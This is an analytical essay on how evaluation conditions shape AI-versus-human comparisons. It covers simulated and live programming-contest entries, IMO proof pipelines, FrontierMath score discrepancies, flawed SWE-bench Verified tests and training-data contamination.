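o1's single-attempt score was below the first of these figures and above the last. It answered without web search, so experts working from memory would have had the same restriction. If OpenAI's recruits could use the web, they had help that o1 lacked, and its lead is more impressive. If they had to hurry or had little reason to try hard, the 70% is too low and makes o1's lead look larger than it should. A reader can't tell which is closer to the truth, and the 70% remains the figure most often compared with AI scores on this benchmark.

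### When the human baseline includes AI

GPQA's 2023 ban on AI assistants made its test of human participants only slightly less realistic. In 2026, such a ban takes away an ordinary working tool from people who write software. Some evaluators now allow AI help, but this makes the result harder to interpret as a human score.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the job of an applied scientist who builds AI agents for businesses. The seven tasks include checking supplier invoices and helping bank customers. The builder, a person or a model, questions a simulated business user, writes an agent and submits it for testing on new data. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours and access to the coding assistant Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared them with an automated builder that ran on the same model.

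| Task | Two human attempts, with AI allowed | AI builder, mean of three successful builds |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier invoices | 99%, 99% | 72% |
| Customer calls | 45%, 74% | 64% |
| Compliance review | 43%, 66% | 35% |
| Slides | 43%, 64% | 70% |
| Airline service | 56%, 68% | 61% |
| Customer records | 51%, 70% | 65% |
| Bank service | 9%, 21% | 9% |

Averaged over the seven tasks, the people scored 58% and the AI builder 54%, and the paper concludes that neither side was consistently ahead. It introduces the comparison by noting that baselines without AI are rare for this kind of benchmark, but its own participants were allowed to use Opus 4.8. Their scores therefore come closer to measuring what a person adds to the model. Because no participants were barred from using AI, the seven tasks can't show whether the model alone had passed unaided experts. If the assistant raised the participants'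 scores, as seems likely, allowing it makes any lead the model has over unaided experts look smaller.

People drew out 83% of the relevant requirements from the business user, who revealed details only when asked, while Opus 4.8 drew out 59%. This suggests that the people themselves contributed to their small lead. Some of the lead may still come from their software, because Claude Code gives the model dedicated tools for reading, editing and searching files, while the automated builder used a plain command line. Srivastava and colleagues found that such differences can have a large effect for some models. On a stricter measure that counts the worst of three builds, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 11.9% in their own system and 33.3% in OpenAI's Codex. However, the comparison favoured the AI by leaving out its failed builds while keeping every human attempt. With two people per task, a four-point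 difference in either direction would be weak evidence.

An evaluator who takes human results from public records can't set rules about which tools people use. Holmes and Schmitt compared models with the five fastest recorded human solutions to each of 50 Project Euler problems published between May 2025 and April 2026. AI tools were widely available throughout that period, and they warn that some of the fastest times may come from people working with AI, particularly on the later problems. Selecting the fastest solutions makes this problem worse, because people who get a quick solution from a model are more likely to be in the sample.

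AI help for the human solvers makes the models look worse, because it shortens the times they are compared against. Holmes and Schmitt used these solvers' times to calculate time horizons like METR's, and GPT-5.4's was 4.3 hours. If AI help had cut every recorded human time in half, the same calculation with unaided times would give 8.6 hours. The share of solutions that had AI help is unknown. Apart from any AI help, the estimate also depends on which people are included. Using only the fastest person on each problem gives 2.7 hours, while using the fastest fifty gives 107 hours, partly because many of those fifty probably began long after the problem appeared.

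The help would also distort the trend if it became more common over time. Newer models were tested on more of the recent problems than older models were, so shorter human times on those problems would lower the newer models' results and make progress look slower than it was.

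## What does a simulated contest entry measure?

Programming contest organisers publish the problems and every contestant's result, so developers can enter a model after the event and compare it with the human contestants. They must first settle questions that don't arise for a contestant, such as how many programs the model may write and how fast to assume it worked, and their answers affect the model's rank. Since 2025, AI systems have also entered several major contests while they were running, so simulated results can be compared with live ones.

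### How a Codeforces rating works

Codeforces contests last two or three hours. The points for a problem fall as time passes, and failed submissions reduce the score, so both speed and accuracy count. During the contest, the site runs each program on a preliminary set of tests, but the full set decides the final score.

Every regular contestant has a rating, which works much like a chess rating. If contestant A has rating R_A and contestant B has rating R_B, the chance that A finishes above B is

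1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

With equal ratings, the chance is 50%. A lead of 200 points raises it to 76% and a lead of 400 points to 91%. (OpenAI's paper on its programming models prints the formula without the first 1 in the denominator, which must be a slip, since the result could then exceed 100%.)

The formula also turns a finishing place into a rating. Suppose a contest has 100 participants rated 1600 and ten rated 2400. A newcomer whose true level is 2000 should expect about nine of the weaker group (one in eleven) and about nine of the stronger group (ten in eleven) to finish ahead. The newcomer should therefore finish around 19th, and someone who finishes 19th has performed like a contestant rated 2000.

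DeepMind's AlphaCode set the precedent for simulated contest entries in 2022. It got credit for a problem if any of its ten submissions passed. Alarifi and Alam report that it ranked on average in the top 54.3% in contests with more than 5,000 participants. AlphaCode 2 reached the 85th percentile. OpenAI later adopted the ten-submission rule for its models.

### The twelve contests behind o3's rating

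In February 2025, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gave an early version of o3 a Codeforces rating of 2724. That was higher than 99.8% of competitors and would have placed the model among the top 200 active participants. The model is now obsolete, but an appendix describes the simulation in unusual detail, so we can examine whether each design choice raised or lowered the rating.

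OpenAI used twelve contests from December 2023 to August 2024, all open to the site's stronger division and held after the model's training data ends. It also searched the training data for the test problems and found none, so memorised solutions are unlikely to have raised the rating. OpenAI left out one contest because it contained an interactive problem, in which a program exchanges messages with the grader. Leaving it out could have raised or lowered the rating, but probably not by much.

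o3 had ten submissions per problem, and OpenAI judged them on the full set of tests. A person whose subtly wrong program passes the preliminary tests learns of the error only after the contest and gets no points for that problem, whereas o3 could try again. This raises o3's rating, but OpenAI argued that the effect was small because preliminary tests in these contests are usually strong and o3 rarely submitted a wrong program before a correct one. The results support this, since o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems, 62 of them with the first submission.

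On the other hand, o3's ten submissions were independent. This lowers its rating, because o3 could not look for the mistake and repair its program after a failed submission, as a contestant can.

Speed was harder to simulate, because a program's solving time depends on how many processors the developer has. OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed tries. According to the paper, o3's actual speed on a very large cluster would have produced a higher rating. This scoring is less severe when o3 is compared with a human contestant, because people solve problems one after another and run out of time. o3 received a typical solver's points for every problem it solved, whether or not one person could have solved them all within one contest.

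OpenAI then calculated o3's place in each of the twelve contests and found the rating that made those places most likely. When OpenAI tested this method on people, it recovered their known ratings, so this last step probably introduced little bias.

### What selection added

The choice that helped o3 most was to have it write 1,162 programs for each problem. A trained scoring function then ranked the programs to decide which to submit. Problem 1916E counted as solved this way, when six of its 1,162 programs were correct.

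On eleven of the 73 solved problems, ten random picks would have failed more often than not, and would have solved about two of the eleven in total. Seven of the eleven had difficulty ratings of 2500 or more, so selection helped most on the problems that separate very good contestants from the rest.

OpenAI's counts of correct programs are enough to work out how o3 would have done under other rules.

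| Programs submitted for each problem | Problems solved, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| One, picked at random | 46 on average |
| Ten, picked at random | 62 on average |
| The top-ranked program only | 62 |
| Up to ten, in order of rank | 73 |
| All 1,162 | 79 |

Submitting only o3's top-ranked program for each problem solved as many problems as submitting ten of its programs chosen at random. The ranking also came close to the limit for any selection method, since o3 had written a correct program for only 79 of the problems.

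The single random program isn't a fair stand-in for a human contestant either, because people can submit more than once and they test and discard bad ideas before submitting. A fair figure probably lies between 46 and 73, but OpenAI didn't calculate ratings for these alternatives.

It did publish such ratings for o1-ioi, the model it had trained for the 2024 informatics olympiad.

| Selection method for o1-ioi | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
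|---|---|---|
| None | 1807 | 93rd |
| Reject programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| Full clustering and ranking | 2214 | 98th |

The model was the same in all three rows. By the rating formula, o1-ioi with full selection would finish above o1-ioi without it in about 91% of contests. The extra programming training that turned o1 into o1-ioi added 134 points, about a third of the 407 that selection added.

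Some of those 407 points are easy to defend, because a sensible contestant also runs a program on the sample tests before submitting it. The middle rating of 2092 therefore arguably matches human behaviour better than 1807 does. The last 122 points come from comparing large numbers of programs, which nobody can do by hand in two hours.

A single rating also doesn't show how differently o3 and people earn their points. Codeforces rates problems on the same scale as contestants, so a contestant has about an even chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own. A person rated 2724 would solve a problem rated 2000 about 98% of the time and one rated 3400 about 2% of the time. o3 failed on a problem rated 2000, for which only one of its 1,162 programs was right, but solved one rated 3400, for which 143 programs were right. Its rating summarizes reasonably well where it would have finished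 in these contests, but doesn't show which problems it could solve.

The best human contestants solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered, compared with 72% for o3.

### Simulations under other rules

Researchers outside the large AI companies have run their own simulated entries, usually with far fewer programs per problem. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses 403 problems from 72 official contests held by 14 informatics olympiads between 2023 and 2025, with the organisers' own tests, about 60 per problem. Each model wrote eight programs for each problem, and only the highest-scoring one counted.

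On average, OpenAI's GPT-5 did better than 82% of the human contestants. It would have won gold in half the contests and a medal of some kind in 89%. Zou and colleagues matched contestants to their Codeforces profiles and gave GPT-5 a rating of 2414.

GPT-5's rating is 310 points below that of o3, an older model, because the test conditions differed, not because GPT-5 was worse at programming. GPT-5 was allowed eight programs per problem, without ranking them, and was compared with olympiad students on olympiad problems. The best-of-eight rule is still generous in one respect, because the best program is chosen using the hidden tests, but a student at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) may submit 50 times and learn from each result. Ratings from simulations with different rules can't be used to decide which model is better, even if both are on the Codeforces scale.

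A model's ranking also depends on how long it reasons. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b beat 60% of contestants at its normal setting and 73% when set to reason longer.

*AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark from the Chinese company ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, is stricter. It averages results over four attempts at each of 456 problems from olympiads and university contests. The best model, o4-mini at high effort, solved 35.5% on a single attempt and 46.6% when one success in four attempts was enough. The benchmark doesn't rank models against human contestants, but it uses contest results to grade difficulty, and o4-mini solved only 3.8% of the hardest problems.

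ByteDance concluded that existing benchmarks overstated the models' abilities, partly because wrong programs could pass weak tests. For *AetherCode*, 67 experienced competitors wrote stricter tests designed to catch known wrong solutions. But the benchmark capped each answer at 32,768 tokens. Some models need much more than that for an olympiad problem, so the cap may partly explain the low scores.

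CodeElo and LiveCodeBench Pro, two other benchmarks that compare models with human contestants, avoid weak tests by sending the programs to Codeforces for judging. As *AetherCode* points out, the site forbids automated access to its judging pages and limits how often anyone can submit, which makes these evaluations hard to repeat.

The October 2026 study by Alarifi and Alam is at the strict end of the range. They allowed GPT-5.5 a single submission and listed in a table how their conditions differed from those of IOI contestants. GPT-5.5 averaged about 31 points out of 100 over 81 runs on Message, a 2024 task about sending data through a partly sabotaged channel. One program from the much older o1-ioi scored 79.64 on the same task, but OpenAI found it by submitting 10,000 programs.

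The wording of the request also affected the score. On a task from 2022, GPT-5.5's average ranged from 58 to 79 points across nine phrasings of the same problem. A developer can try several phrasings and report the best score, while a contestant gets one official statement.

By 2026, strong models no longer needed many attempts to do well on recent contests. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models with one program per problem. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 averaged 66% of the points on the 2025 IOI, about 396 out of 600, which would have comfortably earned a silver medal. It made one submission per task, while students were allowed 50. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an average of 8.4 of the 12 problems from the 2025 university finals, a little short of the nine that earned the last gold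 medal. These problems had been public for some time, and Ficek and colleagues could keep them out of the training data only for their own models.

### Simulated and live results in 2025

A live entry removes several of the developer's choices. The problems are new, time is limited, and the developer can't repeat a bad run. The developer can still use as much hardware as it likes.

| Contest | System | Time and attempts | Hardware | Result |
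|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 | Several OpenAI models | Five hours a day; 50 submissions per task | Not reported | Sixth, compared with 330 students |
| University finals (ICPC) 2025 | GPT-5 and an experimental OpenAI model | Five hours; nine submissions on the last problem | Not reported | 12 of 12 problems; the best team solved 11 |
| University finals (ICPC) 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Ten solving times adding up to 677 minutes | Not reported | 10 of 12 problems, equal to second place |
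| AtCoder finals 2025, heuristic division | A custom OpenAI model | Ten hours without human help | Not reported | Second |
| AtCoder finals 2026, algorithm division | An OpenAI model comparable to GPT-5.6 | Seven hours; several attempts at the hard problems | Not reported | First, with 8,300 points to 4,300 |
| IOI 2026 | Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | Five hours a day; 50 submissions per task | Up to 760 graphics processors | 535.4 points; the best student had 498.27 |

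An earlier live entry shows that a percentile from one contest doesn't carry over to another, because the competitors differ. In 2024, o1-ioi was in the 98th percentile on Codeforces by simulation and in the 49th at the live IOI. Anyone can join Codeforces, but each country selects at most four contestants for the IOI.

A year later OpenAI's result at the IOI was far better. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025), the company ran several general models and used another model and a simple rule to choose among their programs. It had not trained any model for the contest. OpenAI competed in a separate online track for AI, under the same time and submission limits as the students.

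In February, OpenAI had reported a simulated gold for o3 on the 2024 tasks. The live gold in August broadly supports that claim, since the company's systems could evidently reach this level under contest conditions. It can't confirm o3's score, because the live entry used newer models. *LiveOIBench*, using eight programs, placed GPT-5 at the 82nd percentile, which underestimated how well OpenAI's full system would do against the world's best students.

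Other developers later tried the 2025 IOI tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a small Nvidia model scored 439.28 points with up to 2,000 generated programs and 507.66 with up to 5,000. The lower score is one point above the gold cutoff. A live entrant has to choose between such limits before seeing the results.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams of three, who share one computer for five hours. A problem counts as solved only if the team's program passes every test. Teams that solve the same number of problems are ranked by total time, which is the sum of the minutes from the start of the contest to each solution, plus 20 minutes for each failed submission on a problem they eventually solved.

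The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system received the problems as the usual PDF and had five hours to solve them, as the human teams did. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest*, credits GPT-5 with 11 of the 12 solutions. The experimental model solved the remaining problem on its ninth submission. The eight failed submissions would have added 160 penalty minutes to a human team's time, but no time penalty could have changed OpenAI's place because it had solved more problems than anyone else.

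Working on problems in parallel could have raised Gemini's rank by at most two places, so it can't account for the gold medal. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini's total of 677 minutes would have put it second. Gemini could work on all the problems at once, while the members of each human team had to take turns at one computer. The standings kept by CPHOF, an archive of contest results, show that two teams below Gemini also solved ten problems, with totals of 1,116 and 1,425 minutes, and that every team below those two solved nine or fewer. Without any advantage in speed, Gemini would therefore have finished fourth at worst, which still earns gold.

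In a simulation of the same contest, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports solving ten problems with up to 1,000 submissions for each, eight of them within 100. A team with 99 failed submissions on one problem would receive a 33-hour penalty. The model's fourth place is still correct under the ranking rules, since only three teams had solved ten or more problems, but it depended on far more submissions than any team could realistically make.

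AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, holds annual finals in two divisions. In the algorithm division, contestants solve mathematical problems exactly. In the heuristic division, they spend hours improving an approximate solution to one open-ended problem, such as planning a schedule or a route, and the highest score wins.

A human narrowly beat OpenAI's model in the 2025 heuristic final, which was held live. GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* reports that the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, finished about 9.5% ahead of the model. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* adds that the model worked alone under the same rules as the human contestants and that OpenAI sponsored the event. Fatigue put Dębiak at a disadvantage, since he had hardly slept during three days of competitions, according to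 heise's *AI loses in coding duel*.

An OpenAI spokesperson told GovTech that models like o3 "rank among the top 100 in coding/math contests". OpenAI's own paper had estimated that o3 would rank in the top 200 on Codeforces, but the spokesperson didn't mention that this estimate came from simulated entries. The AtCoder final didn't test the claim, because its heuristic problems, unlike those on Codeforces, reward long optimisation. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough in 2025 for the algorithm division, which is closer to Codeforces.

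The Japanese company Sakana AI has entered ordinary AtCoder heuristic contests, which have larger and less selective fields. *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the company's agent came 21st among 1,000 people in May 2025. Sakana AI reported that it placed first against 804 people in a later four-hour contest, using several leading models and a large amount of test-time compute.

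### Simulated and live results in 2026

OpenAI won both AtCoder divisions in 2026. Understanding AI reports that the organisers deliberately chose a problem for the heuristic division that should favour people. Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score. In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that none of the twelve finalists solved.

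OpenAI tested its system on past contests while preparing for that one, so its simulated and live results can be compared directly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* quotes Borys Minaiev, who works on OpenAI's reasoning models. In those tests, the system had typically solved everything in under an hour. In the live contest, it solved three problems at about that pace, but the fourth took around three hours and the last took even longer. Minaiev said these two were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen before.

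The simulations had therefore correctly predicted how many problems the system would solve, but poorly predicted how fast it would solve them. Past contests could show only how the system performed at past levels of difficulty. If the contest had lasted two hours, as many do, the system would have solved three of the five problems and still been ahead, since no human had solved more than one by then.

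The system had no internet access, and a small program around the model let it use more computation on each problem. Each finalist worked alone for the same seven hours. The margin of victory was large, but it's impossible to tell from the contest how much came from the model and how much from the hardware.

Nvidia's entry in the IOI in August 2026 is much better documented. Ficek and colleagues ran their system on the contest problems before they became public, with the same time and submission limits as the students and no internet access. The system scored 535.4 points. The top human, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). The organisers did not rank the system or supervise the run, so Nvidia enforced the rules itself.

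The system used its submissions much more like a student would than o1-ioi had two years earlier. It wrote 200 programs for a task and submitted ten that differed from each other as much as possible. It then read their scores on each part of the task and wrote 200 new programs, using three of the earlier ones and their scores as a guide. After four such rounds, it wrote another 1,000 programs, tested them on inputs it had made up, and submitted the ten that looked best.

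Feedback from the grader raised the system's score considerably. In a simulation on the 2025 tasks, a general version of the system averaged 343.9 points after its first ten submissions, just enough for silver, and 502.0 after all five rounds, far above the gold cutoff. Students get the same kind of feedback, so this part of the gain doesn't come from unequal rules.

The system may have written 10,800 programs, up to 1,800 for each of six tasks, in the same ten hours in which a student writes a few dozen at most. If the programs were as long as the model's answers to the 2025 tasks, they would total roughly 900 million tokens. Ficek and colleagues themselves call the result a comparison under equal time and submission limits "rather than an equal-resource comparison".

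Even with 760 processors, Nvidia had to store the model's numbers with less precision to write so many programs in time, a compromise that a simulation could have avoided. The lower precision made the model 3.7 times as fast but reduced its score with one program per task from 59.4% to 52.8% on the 2025 problems. The lower score is about 317 points, which would have earned a bronze medal that year.

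After the contest, the team ran its general method five more times on the 2026 tasks. The runs averaged 521.7 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The average was close to the live score, probably because the same people ran the simulations and the live entry under the same rules. The range also shows how much a single run depends on luck. On its worst run, the system would have finished about three points behind Xu.

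## When do test conditions understate the AI?

Extra attempts, days of computing and tools that students aren't allowed to use make an AI look better against people. Other test conditions lower a model's score below what it can achieve, so the comparison understates its ability.

A cap on output length, for example, limits how much a reasoning model can think, because it thinks in writing. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI's documentation for the first version of that mathematics benchmark, records a tenfold increase in the token limit in November 2025, to a million per problem, because models were reaching the old limit increasingly often. A model that reached the limit without submitting an answer got no credit. A fixed cap therefore becomes more restrictive as newer models reason for longer. Low reasoning effort lowers scores in much the same way. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 scored 33%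 at low effort and 85% at a higher setting.

A test can understate an AI's ability when it withholds tools that people have. Project Euler's problems are written for people with a computer, so *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on newly published contests, let models run code up to 20 times per problem.

Even a bad connection can lower a score. When Epoch AI tested a preview of Gemini 3 Pro on the 48 hardest private FrontierMath problems, the runs on three problems failed for technical reasons despite at least ten retries each, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. The model solved about one problem in five, so the failures probably lowered its score by less than one problem. A model that solves nine in ten would have lost nearly three problems, or between five and six percentage points.

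### Thirteen points or thirty-five at the olympiad

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available at the time, got very different results on the 2025 IMO problems under two set-ups. In the test by Balunovic and colleagues, it wrote 32 proofs for each problem and chose one through a knockout tournament that it judged itself. Two human experts then marked the chosen proof without knowing which model had written it. Gemini averaged 13.3 of 42 points over four runs, below the 19 needed for bronze.

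Huang and Yang had the same model, Gemini, check its own proofs repeatedly. After Gemini wrote a proof, they told it to act as an olympiad grader, quote every flaw, and classify each as a critical error or a gap in the justification. Gemini then used this list to revise the proof and checked it again. The pipeline produced proofs for five of the six problems, the same five that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's unreleased models had solved.

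| | MathArena | Huang and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 32 separate proofs per problem | Successive revisions of a proof |
| Use of the model's own judgement | To pick one proof | To find flaws and repair them |
| Hints | None | For two problems at first, later none |
| Evidence for the score | Marks from two human judges | The full proofs, published for anyone to check |
| Result | 13.3 points | Five problems, worth 35 points |

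(Huang and Yang put their accuracy at about 85.7%, which would be 36 points. Five complete solutions are worth 35, the minimum for gold that year.)

MathArena spent a substantial amount on its test, about $108 for one Gemini run over the six problems, and selecting among proofs helped a great deal. A judge who looked through some of the unselected proofs estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without selection. But revision can produce a proof better than all the earlier ones, which choosing among 32 proofs can't do. Each round of revision also gives the model a new allowance for reasoning, so it doesn't have to find the idea, write the proof and check it within a single answer.

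Students reread their proofs during the exam and fix the gaps they find. In MathArena's set-up, Gemini could not revise a draft after submitting it, so its score of 13.3 probably understates how it would do under matched conditions. The pipeline's 35 points don't come from matched conditions either, since it had no exam time limit.

The hints are a more obvious form of help. In the first version, Huang and Yang told the model to try induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. Contestants get no such advice, and choosing the right method can be a large part of solving a problem. Huang and Yang later removed the hints, changed nothing else in the code, and still obtained both proofs, though it took more computation.

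GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 also solved the same five problems in the pipeline, without hints. Grok 4 had averaged only 5 points in the MathArena test, where many of its first responses gave little more than a final answer. Such responses earn almost nothing in a contest that asks for proofs, so some of its low score may reflect a failure to write out proofs rather than an inability to do the mathematics.

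### Three times the score on FrontierMath

OpenAI and Epoch AI have published very different FrontierMath scores for the same models. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% for o3, when earlier models had solved no more than 2% of the problems, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. For the smaller o3-mini at high effort, the two organizations' scores differed by 21 points.

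| Model | OpenAI's result | Epoch AI's result |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 32% on the first attempt, with Python | 11%, with Python |
| o3 | 25.2% (December 2024 preview) | About 10% (April 2025 release) |

Epoch AI, which had no part in OpenAI's tests, suggested why their results differed. OpenAI might have used a more powerful set-up around the model, more test-time compute, or a different set of problems. OpenAI's results may come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

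The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap between o3-mini's score of 32% on 180 problems and the 11% that Epoch AI measured on the newer set of 290. A score of 32% means the model solved about 58 problems. If all 180 had remained in the newer set and the model had failed every problem added later, it would still have scored 58 out of 290, or 20%. Even if ten of the problems it solved had been moved to Epoch AI's public sample, it would have scored 17%. Several points of the gap must therefore come from the set-up, the computing power, the version of the model or chance. Both evaluations allowed Python, so access to it doesn't explain the difference.

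Dataconomy (2025) reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, attributed o3's score of over 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", and that a lower score OpenAI had published matched Epoch AI's 10%. The released o3 was also a different model from the December preview, so the set-up may not explain the whole gap between the two scores.

The blog post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* shows how hard it is for an outsider to tell whether a model could do better under other conditions. Its author, an IMO silver medalist, tried o3-mini on Hungarian school competitions with various prompts and a few attempts per problem. The model did worse than the author had done in ninth grade. It seemed to go in circles, and the author doubted that more time would help. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, replied that he had seen the reasoning behind OpenAI's high o3-mini score,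 and that it was extremely long and the model used the extra length to catch its own errors and backtrack. He also knew of no way for the public to get that level of performance. The author accepted the correction but still thought the discrepancy came mainly from the type of problem, since FrontierMath problems require a number or a similar answer and the Hungarian problems required proofs.

Which score to use depends on the comparison, because 32% is evidence of what OpenAI could get out of o3-mini and 11% is evidence of what its customers could get. Epoch AI guessed that human teams would score 30–50% on the full benchmark, so the higher score is just inside that range and the lower one is far below it.

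OpenAI's models may also have had too much help on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's blog post *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and has the questions and solutions to all but 50 of them. Having the solutions doesn't mean that OpenAI trained on them. A much lower score on the 50 held-out problems than on equally hard problems from the other 250 would suggest that access had helped, while similar scores would make that unlikely. In March 2025 a commenter on the post could find no published results for the held-out set.

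### Nested sentences and missing instructions

People in experiments usually get instructions and some practice, while a language model may get only the test items. Andrew Lampinen examined how this difference affects tests of whether language models can follow grammar through nested clauses.

One such sentence is "The keys that the guard near the doors carries are old." The verb "carries" must agree with "guard", not with "doors" right before it, and "are" must agree with "keys", eight words earlier. Earlier studies had concluded that people handle these structures more reliably than language models, which did worse than chance on some of them. But the people had received instructions and substantial training, while the models had seen no examples.

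A language model continues whatever text it receives, and a single odd sentence doesn't indicate that the task is to get grammatical agreement right. Lampinen therefore placed a short prompt with example sentences before each test item. The prompt contained much less material than the people's training. With it, large models consistently outperformed the human results, including on sentences nested more deeply than any tested on people.

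The improvement remained when Lampinen varied the grammatical structures and vocabulary in the prompt to test whether the examples had given the answers away, for instance by showing the pattern that the model had to complete. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may not have been above chance on the hardest structures at the start of the experiment, so they too seem to have needed practice with the task.

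This reverses the earlier conclusion that the models could not process these sentences as reliably as people, without any change to the models. That conclusion depended on giving only the people a chance to learn the task. The new result doesn't show that models learn grammar as efficiently as people, since the models had read far more text before the experiment began.

### When the grader is wrong

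A model's correct answer can also be marked wrong. On an automatically marked mathematics test, a program has to extract the answer from the model's text and recognise equivalent answers, such as the same fraction written in two ways. Balunovic and colleagues marked answers with both a purpose-built parser and a language model, and checked each disagreement by hand. They also checked suspiciously short responses, because the company hosting a model may cut off its answers.

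Programming tests are harder to get right. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, gives a model the description of a bug in real software and the code from before the bug was repaired. The model's repair must pass hidden tests that come from the original human repair. OpenAI introduced the set in 2024 after engineers had screened 1,699 tasks for flawed tests, and it became a standard measure of programming ability.

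In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand one particular way of writing the repair | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions |
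| Tests too wide: they check things the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The original repair fixed three faults, the description covers one, and the tests check all three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | – |

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If nobody could pass them without guessing or already knowing the hidden requirements, a model that solved every task correctly would still score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure improvement.

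The models had to pass hidden tests built around the original programmers' repairs, including the programmers' choice of function names and of how many faults to fix at once. Those repairs were therefore bound to pass. Treating this as a human score of 100% puts the best model 19 points behind people, although the faulty tests could account for as much as 16 of those points. A proper comparison would give other programmers the same descriptions and hidden tests. Many of them would presumably fail the faulty tasks too, which would lower the human score as well as the model's.

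But models can also score higher on SWE-bench Verified by remembering solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter, something it evidently learned in training. OpenAI found that models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce original repairs or details of the task descriptions from memory. No one has measured well enough whether faulty tests lower the scores more than remembered solutions raise them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it as flawed, and notes that Epoch AI significantly upgraded its own set-up in the same month, which makes its earlier and later scores harder to compare.

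FrontierMath had similar errors. In January 2026, Epoch AI discovered that its grader had rejected correct solutions from GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three effort settings to one of the hardest problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that, after a larger audit, the June 2026 version corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose while the ranking stayed about the same. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. An error that takes the same point from every model hardly affects which model comes first, but it does affect a comparison with people who answered other questions or had a different grader. A stable ranking is therefore not evidence that the human comparison is sound.

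### Can every failure be blamed on the set-up?

If repeated checking can raise a score from 13 points to 35, a model's defenders can answer any failure by saying that nobody has found the right set-up yet, and no result could prove them wrong. Any student who failed to win a medal could likewise say that a better coach might have made the difference.

The argument that an AI failed because of its set-up is convincing only when someone builds a better set-up and it works. Huang and Yang did this for five of the IMO problems. On the sixth, their pipeline failed with all three models, and Gemini's attempted proof relied on a false assumption about how the tiles could be placed. The original set-up is a good explanation for the failures that disappeared, but these results suggest that the models could not solve Problem 6.

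A claim that a test understated an AI is also more convincing when it predicts later results than when it only explains a poor score. After models did badly on the US olympiad in March 2025, a writer at Epoch AI argued that models such as o3-mini already had much of what they needed for many of the problems and could solve them with minor improvements. Gemini Deep Think later solved one of the problems the writer had singled out. This supports the forecast, but Deep Think is a different system, so it doesn't prove that o3-mini could have solved the problem.

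A set-up that raises the score may also give the model too much help. Huang and Yang built their pipeline when the IMO problems were already public, and their early hints show that they knew which methods worked, so they could have unintentionally tuned the instructions to those six problems. They could not have done this for the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, which took place after they released their code. MathArena independently ran that code on the competition's problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pipeline scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human participants. The model on its own scored 57.7%, which would have put it 92nd. This is strong evidence that a single answer had understated the model's ability.

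Fresh problems can also reveal help from training. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. Because one exam may be harder than the other, they used human results to adjust for difficulty, assuming that a model should match about the same percentile of students each year. Most models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 exam than this predicted, and a preview version of QwQ-32B did nearly 60 points better. The most likely explanation is that the 2024 questions, which had been online longer, were in the training data. The difference was much smaller for the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, a less famous contest.

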